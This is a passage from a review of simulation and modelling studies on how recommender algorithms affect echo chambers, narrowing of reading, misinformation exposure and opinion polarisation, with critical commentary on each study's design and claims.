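Echo chambers grew under every recommender when homophily was above 0.5 and segregation below 0.3. In such a network, users follow many people who disagree with them, so the recommender can still replace those contacts with like-minded ones. In a segregated network with high homophily, users already follow mostly like-minded people, so there is little left to change. Algorithms that recommend distant accounts, including Personalized PageRank, could even mix segregated communities.

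In the first row, where homophily and segregation were both low, users ended up slightly less similar to the accounts they followed, but it became harder to cross from one side of the debate to the other.

Unfollowing had a much larger effect. The change was +0.76 when users dropped contacts who disagreed with them, compared with +0.08 when they dropped contacts at random. The recommender does not account for all of this change, because users in the comparison runs never unfollowed anyone. Replacing a small share of the recommendations, even with random accounts, reversed the increase on both measures.

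*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes another simulation with a more favourable result. When people were strongly inclined to be influenced by opinions similar to their own, polarisation rose less with any of the recommenders than on a fixed network. The recommended contacts were often more varied than people's existing ones.

### How strongly the recommender favours similar people

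Later work qualifies the finding that echo chambers need considerable homophily at the start. In *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026) simulated a recommender that suggests people based on both similar opinions and shared contacts. An exponent controls how strongly it favours similarity. With an exponent of 1, someone who shares four contacts with a user is about twice as likely to be recommended as someone who shares two, and with an exponent of 2, about four times as likely.

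Without a recommender, or with random recommendations, everyone in this model eventually agrees. Polarisation appeared once the exponent passed a threshold, which was near 1 for recommendations based on similar opinions and higher for those based on shared contacts. Opinion-based recommendation also split the network into disconnected groups more easily. When it was strong, giving a little weight to shared contacts kept the network connected and helped moderate opinions survive.

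The amount of rewiring probably explains much of the difference from the 2021 results. Dantas Franco and colleagues let every user replace a contact at every step, so the recommender could eventually rebuild the whole network. Cinus and colleagues capped recommendations at 40% of the number of links because the network began to break up beyond that, so their design excluded the most extreme outcome.

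### Recommended accounts compared with recommended posts

*Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* compares recommending contacts with recommending individual posts in a simulation of 100 agents run by language models. A new contact exposes a user to all of that person's future posts instead of just one. In one condition, the recommender adds 200 connections to the network before the simulation starts. In the other, the network stays the same, but each post also reaches four users who are not connected to its author. The recommender chooses people either by shared contacts or by a combination of network distance and similar opinions.

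Polarisation, measured as the variance of opinions on a scale from −1 to 1, ended at 0.64 without recommendations. Recommendations raised it by 0.05 to 0.12, but they also gave the agents more posts to read. When the researchers stopped each run once the agents had read as many posts as they did without recommendations, the increases shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08. In these runs, recommending accounts and recommending posts both led to a polarisation of 0.68 when the recommendations were based on shared contacts.

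Even this smaller increase may not come from recommending similar people, because the researchers did not compare it with random recommendations. The agents were also prone to becoming more extreme. After reading a post from the opposing side, they moved further towards their own side in 27% to 40% of cases, depending on the language model. Random recommendations might therefore have polarised them as well.

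### Exposure to misinformation spreaders

Tommasel and Menczer used data on 20,154 Twitter users who shared posts about fact-checked COVID-19 claims in 2020. They found a mismatch between the misinformation spreaders who were recommended and those left at the end. They counted a user as a spreader if more than half of that user's posts in the data were false. The full results include a baseline in which users make the contacts they actually made later instead of recommended ones.

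| | Spreaders among new contacts | Spreaders at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Real later contacts | 18% | 34.5% |
| Random | 38% | 4.2% |
| Content-based | 37% | 20.0% |
| Friends of friends | 20% | 36.7% |
| Popularity-based | 16% | 36.6% |
| Matrix factorisation | 16% | 36.9% |

Popularity-based recommendation looks bad next to content-based filtering but adds only about two percentage points to the baseline. The main effect to explain is the fall under random and content-based recommendation. (The 16% for popularity is also uncertain. It matches the figure for another method, based on shared contacts, as do all four measures of diversity and novelty, so one row may be a copying error.)

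The rule for changing behaviour probably explains the fall. At each step, a random user looks at a set number of contacts and copies them only if they all behave alike. Suppose the user looks at three, and 38% of contacts are spreaders, scattered at random. The three are all spreaders 5% of the time and all non-spreaders 24% of the time. Users therefore give up spreading much more often than they take it up, and the minority shrinks. Spreaders are less likely to give up when a recommender keeps them close together.

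The same rule would have the opposite effect if spreaders were the majority. With 80% spreaders, all three contacts would be spreaders 51% of the time, and there would be no spreaders among them less than 1% of the time. This case is realistic because 80% of the users counted as spreaders once Tommasel and Menczer included the later part of their data. The simulation with real later contacts ended at 34.5%, so it did not reproduce any of this rise. Its results are poor evidence that recommending unfamiliar accounts protects people from false news.

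*Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence from an experiment on Twitter itself. Before the 2022 US midterm elections, the researchers created 20 automated accounts, each of which began by following one Senate candidate. Half then followed accounts that Twitter recommended, and half followed accounts that their existing contacts had retweeted. The recommendations led to dense neighbourhoods in which people followed each other back, the structure usually associated with an echo chamber. Yet these neighbourhoods were more politically mixed than those built from retweets and offered fewer opportunities to encounter false or misleading election stories.

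## Simulated reading over many rounds: narrower feeds and more similar readers

Recommenders can narrow what people read without changing who they follow. To study this, researchers simulate readers without a social network. They repeatedly give the readers lists of recommended items, retrain the recommender on what the readers chose, and measure how varied the reading is and how much it overlaps between readers. None of the studies below labels items as true or false, so a recommender that does well on these measures could still spread a lot of false news.

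### Content-based and collaborative filtering of political news

For *The Interaction between Political Typology and Filter Bubbles in News Recommendation Algorithms* (2021), Liu, Shivaram and colleagues collected more than 900,000 articles from 41 news sources between September 2019 and August 2020. They scored each article from −2 (extreme left) to +2 (extreme right), using the website AllSides' rating of its source, and used text classifiers to sort the articles into 14 topics. The simulation used 40,000 articles, 8,000 for each score, so left and right were equally represented.

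The 900 simulated readers belonged to nine political types from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Each reader had 70 numbers that set how likely they were to like an article, one for every combination of topic and political score. One reader of the "devout and diverse" type had 0.86 for far-left articles on welfare and 0.77 for moderately right-wing ones on immigration. These preferences never changed. The recommenders first learned from 700 articles per reader, then recommended 1,000 more, one at a time, and updated after every like or dislike.

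Content-based filtering used a separate model for each reader, trained on the words of the articles but not their topics or scores. Collaborative filtering used matrix factorisation. Liu and colleagues also built an oracle, a recommender given each reader's true preferences. This is a strength of the design, because someone who likes only right-wing articles would get a one-sided list even from a perfect recommender. They set the oracle so that readers liked the same share of its articles as of the algorithm's, and counted only the remaining differences as bias from the algorithm.

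They measured political variety with normalised entropy:

variety = −(sum of p × log p over the five scores) / log 5

Here p is the share of recommended articles with a given score. The result is 1 if all five scores are equally common and 0 if every article has the same score. A list split evenly between −2 and +2 gets 0.43, as does one split evenly between +1 and +2, so the measure cannot show whether a reader sees both sides.

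Readers with more extreme preferences got less varied lists and liked more of the articles in them. "Country-first conservatives" liked over 60% of their articles under both methods, with an average score of nearly +1. The oracle could get even more likes, but only with more extreme and more uniform lists, so much of the narrowing came from the readers' own tastes.

The two methods added different biases, sometimes even for the same readers and topic. Out of 1,000 recommendations, content-based filtering gave country-first conservatives 113 more far-right articles on immigration than the oracle did, while collaborative filtering gave them fewer than the oracle.

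Readers at both political extremes ended up with a narrower range of topics under content-based filtering than under either alternative, because left- and right-leaning articles use different vocabulary. Right-leaning articles on immigration often use words such as "illegal" and "alien", while left-leaning ones tend to use "undocumented". A model that works from words can therefore infer a reader's position on such a topic after a few likes. It then recommends more articles with the same slant, and the likes they receive reinforce its prediction.

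Collaborative filtering groups people instead. The algorithm treated country-first conservatives as typical right-leaning readers, although they are more conservative on immigration than most of that group. It also filled too much of everyone's list with topics that appealed to every type of reader, such as abortion and trade.

Both methods served readers with mixed views poorly. The "devout and diverse" lean right on most issues but left on race, welfare and health care, and both methods gave them too few left-leaning articles on these three topics. Collaborative filtering did this because it grouped them with consistent conservatives. Content-based filtering did it because articles on different topics share words. "Baby", for example, is common in right-leaning articles on both abortion and health care, so readers who liked such articles on abortion began to receive them on health care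 too. "Opportunity Democrats" received too many left-leaning articles on almost every topic under collaborative filtering.

Unlike the other methods, content-based filtering also gave right-leaning readers more extreme lists than left-leaning readers. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because neutral articles are worded more like left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones. They compared word frequencies using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for those with no words in common. The differences were small but fit this explanation. Neutral articles were 0.102 from moderate-left articles and 0.129 from moderate-right ones, and 0.142 from extreme-left articles and 0.154 from extreme-right ones.

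The weakest step is converting survey answers into preferences. Among solid liberals, 92% think abortion should be legal in all or most cases, and the researchers turned this into a far-left position on abortion for readers of that type. But 92% agreement shows that a group is united, not that its members are extreme. An evenly split type would become a set of readers who all want neutral articles, even if nobody in it did. Some of the "moderate" readers may therefore represent divided groups.

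### Drift towards more extreme articles

Zhang, Zhu and Caverlee (2023), in *Evolution of Filter Bubbles and Polarization in News Recommendation*, used a version of the same 40,000 articles to see what happens when readers' preferences can change. They simulated 500 readers of five types and first showed each of them 140 random articles. The readers then made 40,000 visits in random order, about 80 each, and got five recommendations per visit from matrix factorisation, which the researchers retrained every 200 visits.

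Over time, four of the five groups read articles with more extreme scores, all but the "bystanders", who had the mildest views. The drift appeared even when preferences were fixed, and it was stronger when each click raised the reader's preference for that article's combination of topic and score by 0.03. Zhang and colleagues averaged ten runs but plot the drift as curves without giving numbers for its size.

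The result for fixed preferences is less alarming than it sounds. Suppose a reader likes 90% of articles with a score of −2, 70% of those with −1, 50% of neutral ones, 30% of those with +1 and 10% of those with +2. With random articles, the average score of what they read is −0.8. If a recommender then shows them only their favourite kind, the average becomes −2, although the reader has not changed. An oracle, which knows the reader's preferences exactly, would produce the same shift.

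Where preferences could change, reading an article strengthened the matching preference, and nothing weakened one. Zhang and colleagues also tracked readers' inner positions by multiplying each preference by its political score and summing the results. As printed, this sum has no correction for the growing total of preferences, so it keeps rising for anyone whose reading leans to one side. A reader who goes through 100 single-topic articles with an average score of +1 gains 100 × 0.03 × 1 = 3 points, even if the mix of articles never changes. The growing radicalisation they report on this measure therefore follows largely from the preference rule and the formula.

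They then tried calibration, which re-ranks each list so that its mix of articles matches what the reader chose in the opening random round. They show the results for solid liberals and core conservatives, the two most extreme groups. Calibration slowed the drift for both but did not stop it. This may be partly because readers still click mostly on articles they agree with, even when the list is balanced, and in this model every click strengthens the preference behind it.

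### Variety on a simulated news site

In most of these simulations, people read only what the algorithm recommends. *SIREN* (Bountouridis, Harambam and colleagues, 2019) simulated a news website that had a front page as well as recommendations. The site had 200 readers and published 100 new articles a day for 30 days. Readers and articles were points on a map of topics derived from 2,225 BBC stories. Each day, a reader chose about six articles from those close to their interests, those the editors promoted and five recommended ones. Readers read roughly one recommended article for every five others. After reading an article, a reader could move slightly towards it on the map.

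Long-tail diversity is high when readers choose recommended articles that few others have read, and unexpectedness is high when those articles are far from what the reader usually reads. Item-based filtering and a form of matrix factorisation designed for ranking scored highest on both measures, while popularity-based and random recommendation scored lowest. User-based filtering started close to random recommendation and ended near the top on both. Its improvement on long-tail diversity disappeared when readers' interests stayed fixed. Similar readers probably became easier for the algorithm to identify as readers moved closer together on the map.

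Random recommendation scored badly on diversity because both measures count only recommended articles that people read, and readers mostly ignored the obscure articles that filled the random lists. The scores therefore reflect both variety and appeal, so a low score does not show that an algorithm narrowed anyone's reading.

Item-based filtering did best on diversity, but the map shows that it also drew more readers with unusual interests towards the mainstream than popularity-based recommendation did. Many of these readers never moved at all under popularity-based recommendation. Readers gathered around the centres of the five topics under both methods, though item-based filtering left them in small clusters spread across each topic. For the algorithms with the highest scores, unexpectedness also fell during the simulation.

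### Film recommendations and the attempt to escape

Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020), in *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*, simulated a much tighter feedback loop. They trained a matrix factorisation model on 94,157 ratings from 1,000 users in MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. In each round, the simulated users watched every film the model recommended and gave it exactly the rating the model had predicted. The researchers then retrained the model with these ratings added to the data.

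To measure diversity, they described each film by 1,128 tags, such as "futuristic" or "humorous", with a relevance between 0 and 1 for each. The diversity of a list is the average distance between its films:

distance between two films = √(sum of squared differences in tag relevance)

Users started with an average diversity of 6.75. After ten rounds of 100 films each, or about 1,000 films per user, the recommended films had a diversity of 6.30, about 7% lower. Noordeh and colleagues call this effect profound because it is seven times the statistical uncertainty, which shows only that the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. The full run of 40 rounds came to 4,000 films per user, or 30% of the 13,176 films with tags.

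The simulation strongly favoured narrowing because users never rejected a film or disagreed with a prediction, so the model trained on its own guesses. The study also lacked a non-personalised recommender for comparison, which would be needed to attribute the narrowing to personalisation. Despite the title, the study did not measure echo chambers in the usual sense, because the users had no contact with one another. It also did not report whether users' lists became more alike, so they may have narrowed towards the same films or different ones.

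The general direction fits the narrowing that Barlacchi and colleagues found in 2026 with users who accepted only some recommendations.

Noordeh and colleagues then tested whether a user could escape by changing only their own ratings. They used two kinds of numerical optimisation to search for ratings that would make the recommendations more varied. They also tried simpler methods, such as giving high ratings to random films or to the films least like those the user had watched. None of these methods raised diversity significantly, and the researchers conclude that escape is infeasible.

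That claim is too strong, because a failed search does not prove that there is nothing to find. Earlier, the paper calls the problem only "possibly infeasible". It also judges each attempt with the same simulation, in which users accept whatever is recommended next, whereas a real person who wanted to get out could keep rejecting recommendations.

### One reader's range and the overlap between readers

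Narrowing and homogenisation can occur separately. In *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024) object to earlier work that assumed a trade-off between the two. They measure narrowing by intra-user diversity, which is how varied one person's consumption is, and homogenisation by inter-user diversity, which is how much average consumption differs between people.

Suppose four readers are each interested in a different topic, and each gets a list of four articles.

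| What each reader gets | Topics per reader | Overlap between readers |
|---|---|---|
| The same four popular articles, one per topic | 4 | Complete |
| Four articles on the reader's own topic | 1 | None |
| The same four popular articles, all on one big story | 1 | Complete |
| One random article per topic from a large pool | 4 | Almost none |

The first two rows show why popularity can make readers more alike while personalisation makes them less so. Popularity gives everyone the same list, while a recommender that matches each reader's interests exactly gives readers the same items only where their interests overlap. The third row shows that popularity can also narrow each reader's range, and the fourth shows that lists can be varied and still differ from reader to reader.

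Collaborative filtering falls between the first two rows. It can make readers more like others in their group while keeping the groups apart, as it did with the mixed readers in the political simulation. In the agent-based simulation by Anwar and colleagues, traditional algorithms that learn from past behaviour reduced filter bubbles mainly through their effect on inter-user diversity, which is how much readers differ from one another. They had little effect on intra-user diversity, the range of what each person reads, so the apparent reduction in filter bubbles could simply mean that readers had become more alike.

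Lucherini and colleagues (2021) repeated the simulation by Chaney and colleagues with new software. They measured how much each user's items overlapped with those of the most similar user, and compared this with the overlap under an ideal recommender given every user's true preferences. Each run had 100 users and 100 steps, with 10 new items at each step, and they ran every recommender 400 times. In one version, they trained the recommenders once, after 50 steps of random recommendations. In the other, they retrained them at every step after the first ten.

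When recommenders were trained only once, most raised the overlap at first, but it then fell or grew more slowly. Repeated training produced a much larger increase. This comparison is good evidence for the feedback loop because only the retraining differed. Random recommendation gave about the same overlap as the ideal recommender. In an earlier poster (2020), Lucherini and colleagues reported that both content-based and popularity-based recommendation made users' choices more alike than the ideal recommender did, even though the users' preferences differed.

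The replication confirms the direction of the original results but not their size, since Lucherini and colleagues checked only for a similar overall pattern. It is also a poor basis for ranking the algorithms, because their figures describe different kinds of pairs. The researchers paired each user with the user the recommender rated most similar. Under the content-based recommender, these pairs have similar estimated tastes. But the popularity-based recommender represents every user by the same number, so all users are equally similar and the pairs are more or less random.

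An extended version of the simulation included creators who adapt to their audience by making more of what people chose. Each creator's output narrowed under every recommender, even random choice, and narrowed most under popularity-based recommendation and a method based on users' social connections. A recommender could therefore reduce variety by changing what creators make, an effect that would not appear in simulations with a fixed supply of items.

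Lucherini and colleagues suggest that this also made users more alike. But their measure, the average distance between two users' typical items, increased, which should mean that users became less alike.

### Newer recommenders that generate their suggestions

In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested generative recommenders, which are newer than most of the algorithms discussed so far. A generative recommender describes each item by a short sequence of codes, from broad to specific, and recommends an item by predicting its codes one after another. The researchers compared two such systems, TIGER and OneRec, with SASRec and Mamba4Rec, which score whole items based on the order of a user's past choices.

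The simulation used Amazon purchase records for office supplies (4,905 users and 2,420 products) and toys (19,412 users and 11,924 products). In each of 15 rounds, a language model played every user and chose one of five recommended products. The researchers then retrained the recommender. The table shows the average overlap between two users' lists in the last round (the Jaccard index) and how unevenly recommendations were spread over products in the first and last rounds (the ordinary Gini coefficient).

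| | Overlap, office | Overlap, toys | Gini, toys, first round | Gini, toys, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598 | 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569 | 0.760 |
| TIGER | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933 | 0.970 |
| OneRec | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903 | 0.916 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally less likely to make users alike. The results for office supplies support this, but for toys, OneRec finished with the highest overlap of the four, down from a peak of 0.103 in the fourth round. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference between 0.057 and 0.050 may be due to chance.

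For toys, TIGER's recommendations had the least overlap between users but the most uneven spread over products. Both can be true in a large catalogue, because even a small share of the products can be enough to give users different lists. If a recommender showed 3% of the products equally often and never showed the rest, the Gini coefficient would be 0.97. In the toy data, 3% is about 360 products, which is enough to give most pairs of users completely different lists of five.

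The product categories within each user's list became less varied in most cases. The main exception was OneRec on toys, where variety in the finest categories stayed about 50% above its starting level. On office supplies, TIGER's recommendations came from fewer parts of the catalogue but still offered a choice within each part. Entropy fell by 53.6% for the broadest code but only 13.4% for the most specific one, and the share of recommendations covered by the ten most common broad codes rose from 27% at the start to 87% by the end.

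One of their experiments compared content-based codes, built from product descriptions, with collaborative codes, built from patterns of who bought what, and neither kept more variety in every case. On office supplies, TIGER lost more variety with the purchase-based codes, perhaps because these carry popularity over into the new system, while OneRec showed little difference. On toys, OneRec's more specific codes kept more variety when they were based on purchases.

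It is unclear how far these findings apply to news, because office supplies have no political side and do not go out of date within days. The simulated users also had to choose something from every list, and Yang and colleagues did not compare the simulated behaviour with that of real shoppers.

### Do corrections last?

In the 2023 political simulation, calibration only slowed the drift. Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach report a more encouraging result in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (2026). They tested nine algorithms over 50 rounds on four datasets of films, music and consumer products, with 887 to 10,631 users each. In each round, every user picked one item at random from a list of 30 and rated it, usually at about four stars, and the researchers then retrained the algorithms. They averaged the results over five runs.

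Almost every algorithm, personalised or not, concentrated its recommendations on fewer items as the rounds went on. Popular items also became more popular than chance would explain. On the product data, 8,485 users each added one rating per round to a catalogue of 8,462 items. Random recommendation would therefore give each item about one extra rating per round, but the popularity of the recommended items grew much faster.

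User-based filtering and two neural networks recommended the widest range of items on the two main datasets. The accurate linear models SLIM and EASE tended to use less of the catalogue over time. Both work from relationships between items, as item-based filtering does, so item-based filtering's good diversity scores in the 2019 news simulation may not apply to similar methods. The two studies measure different things, though, because Holzleitner and colleagues looked at all users' recommendations together and did not report how varied each person's choices were.

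One correction for popularity bias re-ranks lists to include more of the less popular items. Another, a form of calibration, matches the popularity of the recommended items to that of the items in the user's history. On the larger film dataset, both reduced the bias towards popular items throughout the 50 rounds, but only at a high weight (0.6 or 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1). On the product data, where each user had rated only a tiny part of the catalogue, the corrections often had a limited effect.

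The two calibration results conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues balanced political positions for readers who clicked on what they already agreed with, while Holzleitner and colleagues balanced popularity for users who chose at random. Users who choose at random are as likely to pick an obscure item on the list as a popular one, so their choices can't counteract the correction. Each pick then enters the training data and reinforces the correction in the next round. The benefit would probably be smaller with users who prefer familiar items.

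### Giving readers control

Readers could also correct the recommender themselves. In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024) tested this between September and December 2021 with 102 people in the United States instead of simulated users.

Participants voted 30 political articles up or down, which took about an hour. Half could only vote, while the other half also had sliders that showed which topics and political positions the system was favouring and let them change the recommendations. The researchers compared each person's 200 top-ranked articles at the start and end. They measured variety with the same entropy formula as in their 2021 simulation, and extremeness as the average distance from a neutral score, on a scale from 0 to 2.

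| Change from start to end | Votes only | Votes and sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Extremeness, everyone | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| Political variety, everyone | −0.16 | −0.17 |

People with sliders moved towards less extreme news on average, but the effect depended on where they started. Extremeness fell by 0.43 for those who started in the middle third and by 0.40 for those in the top third. It rose by 0.15 for those in the lowest third, though a change that small could be chance. Each third had about 17 people, so these figures are rough.

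Variety fell by almost the same amount in both groups, so the sliders did not preserve it. News can become less extreme and less varied at the same time. For example, a list spread evenly over the five political scores has an extremeness of 1.2 and a variety of 1, the maximum. If a reader replaces it with only neutral articles, both numbers fall to 0. Depending on how a filter bubble is defined, that reader has either escaped one or moved into a more moderate one.

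In the experiment, people who could only vote barely changed how extreme their recommendations were. This appears to support the finding of Noordeh and colleagues that ratings alone give users little power, but the design also limited what votes could do. The model that learned from votes supplied only 40% of an article's score. The rest came from how well the article matched the person's stated positions and interests, which only the sliders could change. Each model had also started with roughly 550 example articles based on a questionnaire, so 30 votes were a small addition.

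The group without sliders also provides a modest check on the 2021 simulation. Based on that simulation, Liu and colleagues had expected these people's recommendations to become more extreme and less varied. The recommendations became less varied but not more extreme.

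## Mathematical models of opinion under recommendation

The reading simulations mostly track what people read. Mathematical models of opinion add a rule for how recommendations change what people think. Most are simple enough that researchers can prove what happens in the long run instead of estimating it from repeated runs, but the results depend heavily on the rule. Researchers also use "polarisation" to mean different things, in some models that people become more extreme and in others only that more than one opinion survives.

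### Biased assimilation

In *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* (2012), Dandekar, Goel and Lee started from an older model in which people repeatedly move to a weighted average of their own and their contacts' opinions. They proved that this averaging never increases disagreement between contacts, however strongly people prefer like-minded company, so something else must drive people apart.

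Biased assimilation is the tendency to accept evidence that supports one's views readily and to examine opposing evidence critically. It can make people more extreme when they see mixed evidence, as the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper found in experiments published in 1979.

In the model, an opinion x runs from 0 to 1 and measures support for one side of an issue. Someone who gives their current opinion the weight w, and meets evidence with an average position of s, moves to

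new x = (w × x + x^b × s) / (w + x^b × s + (1 − x)^b × (1 − s))

The exponent b is the strength of the bias. Suppose x is 0.7, w is 1 and the evidence is evenly split, so s is 0.5. Without bias (b = 0), the opinion moves to 0.60. With b = 1 it stays at 0.70, and with b = 2 it rises to 0.73. If someone with b = 2 keeps seeing the same balanced evidence, their opinion approaches 1.

Dandekar and colleagues then placed two equal groups on opposite sides of the issue, equally far from the middle. Let h be how many times more likely a link is within a group than between groups. If the bias b is at least 1, the groups end at 0 and 1. If b is below 2/(h + 1), which is 0.4 when h is 4, they meet in the middle. Between these values, they settle at a fixed distance apart. Homophily can therefore sustain disagreement, but the groups reach the extremes only when bias is strong.

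### When does a recommender polarise its readers?

To study recommenders, Dandekar and colleagues replaced evidence with red and blue books. A reader's opinion x is the share of their books that are red. A biased reader accepts a recommended red book with probability x and a blue one with probability 1 − x, while an unbiased reader is equally likely to accept either.

The recommender polarises a reader if the next book they accept is more likely to be of their majority colour than a book picked at random from their shelf. For a reader whose books are 70% red, this means the next book they accept must have a more than 70% chance of being red.

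Their simplified item-based algorithm, SimpleICF, works as follows:

1. Pick one of the reader's books at random.
2. Go from that book to a random owner of it, and then to a random book that this owner has.
3. Repeat the second step many times from the same starting book.
4. Recommend the book reached most often.

SimpleSALSA walks once from the reader to one of their books, then to an owner of that book, then to one of that owner's books, which it recommends. SimplePPR, a simplified version of Personalized PageRank, repeats this walk many times from the same reader and recommends the book it reaches most often.

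The proofs show that SimpleSALSA and SimpleICF polarise only biased readers, while SimplePPR also polarises unbiased ones. To see why, suppose 70% of a reader's books are red, and the variance of this share across all readers is 0.05. People who own a particular red book tend to own more red books than average, so by the formulas in the proofs, a walk from a red book reaches another red book with probability 0.5 + 2 × 0.05, or 0.6. A walk from a blue book reaches a red one with probability 0.4.

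- SimpleSALSA recommends red with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.54.
- SimpleICF always recommends the colour of its starting book, because repeated walks from a red book reach each red book more often than each blue one. The starting book is red with probability 0.7.
- SimplePPR always recommends red, because walks from this reader favour red books and it keeps only the winner.

| Probability that the book is red | Recommended | Accepted by an unbiased reader | Accepted by a biased reader |
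|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSALSA | 54% | 54% | 73% |
| SimpleICF | 70% | 70% | 84% |
| SimplePPR | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For an unbiased reader, SimpleSALSA is moderating and SimpleICF preserves the balance of colours on the reader's shelf. A biased reader makes both recommenders polarising by rejecting more of the blue books. SimplePPR is polarising even when the reader is unbiased, since it recommends books of only one colour to a reader whose shelf is 54% that colour.

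If red books stood for false stories, SimplePPR would recommend only false stories to this reader and none to a reader with 30% red books. The two readers' average would still be 50%, so averaging a misinformation count over users could hide the change completely.

These results assume that there are equally many red and blue books and that, as the numbers of readers and books grow without limit, every book has about the same share of owners. The model therefore can't represent a viral falsehood, or the effect of dividing by popularity, which held such items back in item-based filtering. The test also covers only the next book a reader accepts, so it leaves out the feedback loop that develops as all readers' collections change.

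Bias may not be necessary for polarisation in richer models either. In *Recommender Systems Issue Polarization in Social Networks*, Belkin and Madsen used an agent-based simulation and found that personalised recommendation increased polarisation slightly but significantly, even among rational users who updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

### Similarity and repetition in user-based filtering

Bellina, Castellano and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of collaborative-filtering-based recommendation algorithms on opinion polarization*, studied user-based filtering without giving users any bias or even any tastes. All users start out the same, and they click only as the recommender's probabilities dictate. When it is user u's turn, the probability of a click on item i is

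P(u, i) = sum over users v of [sim(u, v)^α / sum over w of sim(u, w)^α] × [r(v, i)^β / sum over j of r(v, j)^β]

Here r(v, i) is how often user v has clicked item i, and sim is the cosine similarity between two users' click counts. The exponent α controls how much more weight similar users get than dissimilar ones, and β controls how strongly each user's influence is concentrated on the items they click most. The sum includes user u, so each user's own history counts too.

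The outcome depends on whether each exponent is above or below 1:

| | α below 1 | α above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| β below 1 | Users click all items equally often | Users click all items equally often |
| β above 1 | Everyone settles on the same item | Groups form, each settled on a different item |

A high β makes each user repeat their favourite, and a high α protects a minority from the majority. Suppose β is very high, and sixty users favour one item while forty favour the only other item. If 1% of each user's clicks so far went to the other side's item, the similarity between the two sides is about 0.02. With α at 0.5, a minority user's next click goes to the majority's item with a probability of about 18%. This is far above 1%, so minority users move to the majority's item and the minority disappears. With α at 2, the probability is only 0.06%, so the two sides grow further apart.

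All users can still settle on one item when α is above 1, but this quickly becomes very unlikely as α rises. When α is extremely high, users follow only their own histories, and the probability that N users all settle on the same one of M items is M^(1 − N). For five users and ten items, this is 1 in 10,000. The boundary at α = 1 is exact only for an infinite population, and finite populations need a higher α before they split.

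The exponent α is the same setting as q in the Twitter replay by Fernández and colleagues, where raising it reduced the share of false items in user-based lists. In this model, a higher exponent can divide users into groups, so a platform that raised it to limit false news might create filter bubbles. Dantas Franco and colleagues (2026) later found a similar threshold near 1 for recommending accounts by opinion, which suggests that the effect is not limited to this model.

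The standard formula has α = β = 1 and lies on the boundary, where users have clear favourites but still click many items. Bellina and colleagues compared their model with the listening histories of samples of 1,000 to 5,000 users of the music site last.fm. With β set to 1, an α close to 2 fitted best, though the agreement was only partial.

The model suits music because people replay the same song many times. Few people share one news story hundreds of times, so when the model is applied to news, an "item" has to represent an outlet or an opinion.

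### Why matrix factorisation may divide users

De Marzo, Gravino and Loreto (2023), in *Recommender systems may enhance the discovery of novelties*, compared user-based filtering with matrix factorisation. Their user-based recommender has no adjustable exponents, and each user's choice of items grows whenever that user discovers something new. For an item that is available to everyone, they showed that after many clicks

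change in n(u, i) = (1/t) × weighted average over users v of [n(v, i) − n(u, i)]

where n(u, i) is the share of user u's clicks that went to item i, t is the time so far, and the weights are the similarities between users. This is again a form of repeated averaging, which closes gaps.

Two groups with no clicks in common would not influence each other, but any overlap, however small, starts to make their clicks more alike. Separate groups are therefore unstable, and all users end up clicking any given item equally often. They share a mix of many items, unlike the users in Bellina and colleagues' model who settle on one.

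In a simulation of 128 users, matrix factorisation produced groups whose members had similar habits, with little similarity between groups. De Marzo and colleagues have no proof of this result. A plausible explanation is that matrix factorisation compresses everyone's behaviour into a few hidden traits, which may discard the weak overlaps that slowly bring users together under user-based filtering. If so, allowing more traits should weaken the division.

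Both recommenders also led users to new items faster than they would have found them alone, although the effect was smaller for matrix factorisation. Users can therefore split into groups while each user keeps discovering new items.

The proof for user-based filtering depends on users having no tastes of their own. De Marzo and colleagues acknowledge that real users have different tastes and form distinct communities. Their result shows that user-based filtering need not create divisions where none exist, but not that it would remove existing ones.

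### Following one's own history in a large population

Recommendations based only on a user's own past can't draw on what others like. Iannelli, De Marzo and Castellano (2022), in *Filter Bubble effect in the multistate voter model*, studied this case by extending a model in which people copy the opinions of others chosen at random. Without a recommender, everyone in that model eventually agrees. In the extended version, the user whose turn it is

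- copies a recommendation with probability λ, which is usually the opinion that user has held most often, or
- copies a random member of the population with probability 1 − λ.

When λ is low, everyone still comes to agree, but above a threshold several opinions persist indefinitely. In simulations with 10,000 users and 10,000 possible opinions, the population always reached agreement at λ = 0.04. At 0.05 some runs kept several opinions, and at 0.08 none reached agreement.

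The threshold falls towards zero as the population grows, because chance is much less likely to give one opinion a decisive lead in a large group. Once users have built up histories, the opinions can coexist if the largest opinion's share of the population exceeds the average share by less than λ/(1 − λ). For λ = 0.05, this limit is 5.3 percentage points.

If users start with one of 20 opinions at random, chance typically gives the largest opinion a lead of about four people among 100 users, close to the limit of five. Among 10,000 users, the typical lead is about 40, far below the limit of 526. Random copying can still enlarge the lead, but this takes longer in a large population, and meanwhile users' histories make them less likely to change their opinions.

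Iannelli and colleagues conclude that even very weak personalisation makes consensus impossible in a large population. Large societies rarely agree on anything, with or without recommenders, so this is less alarming than it sounds. In their model, opinions are labels with no distance between them, so nobody can become more extreme. Everyone can also copy everyone else, so the surviving groups are not echo chambers.

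### Individuals can change while the population looks the same

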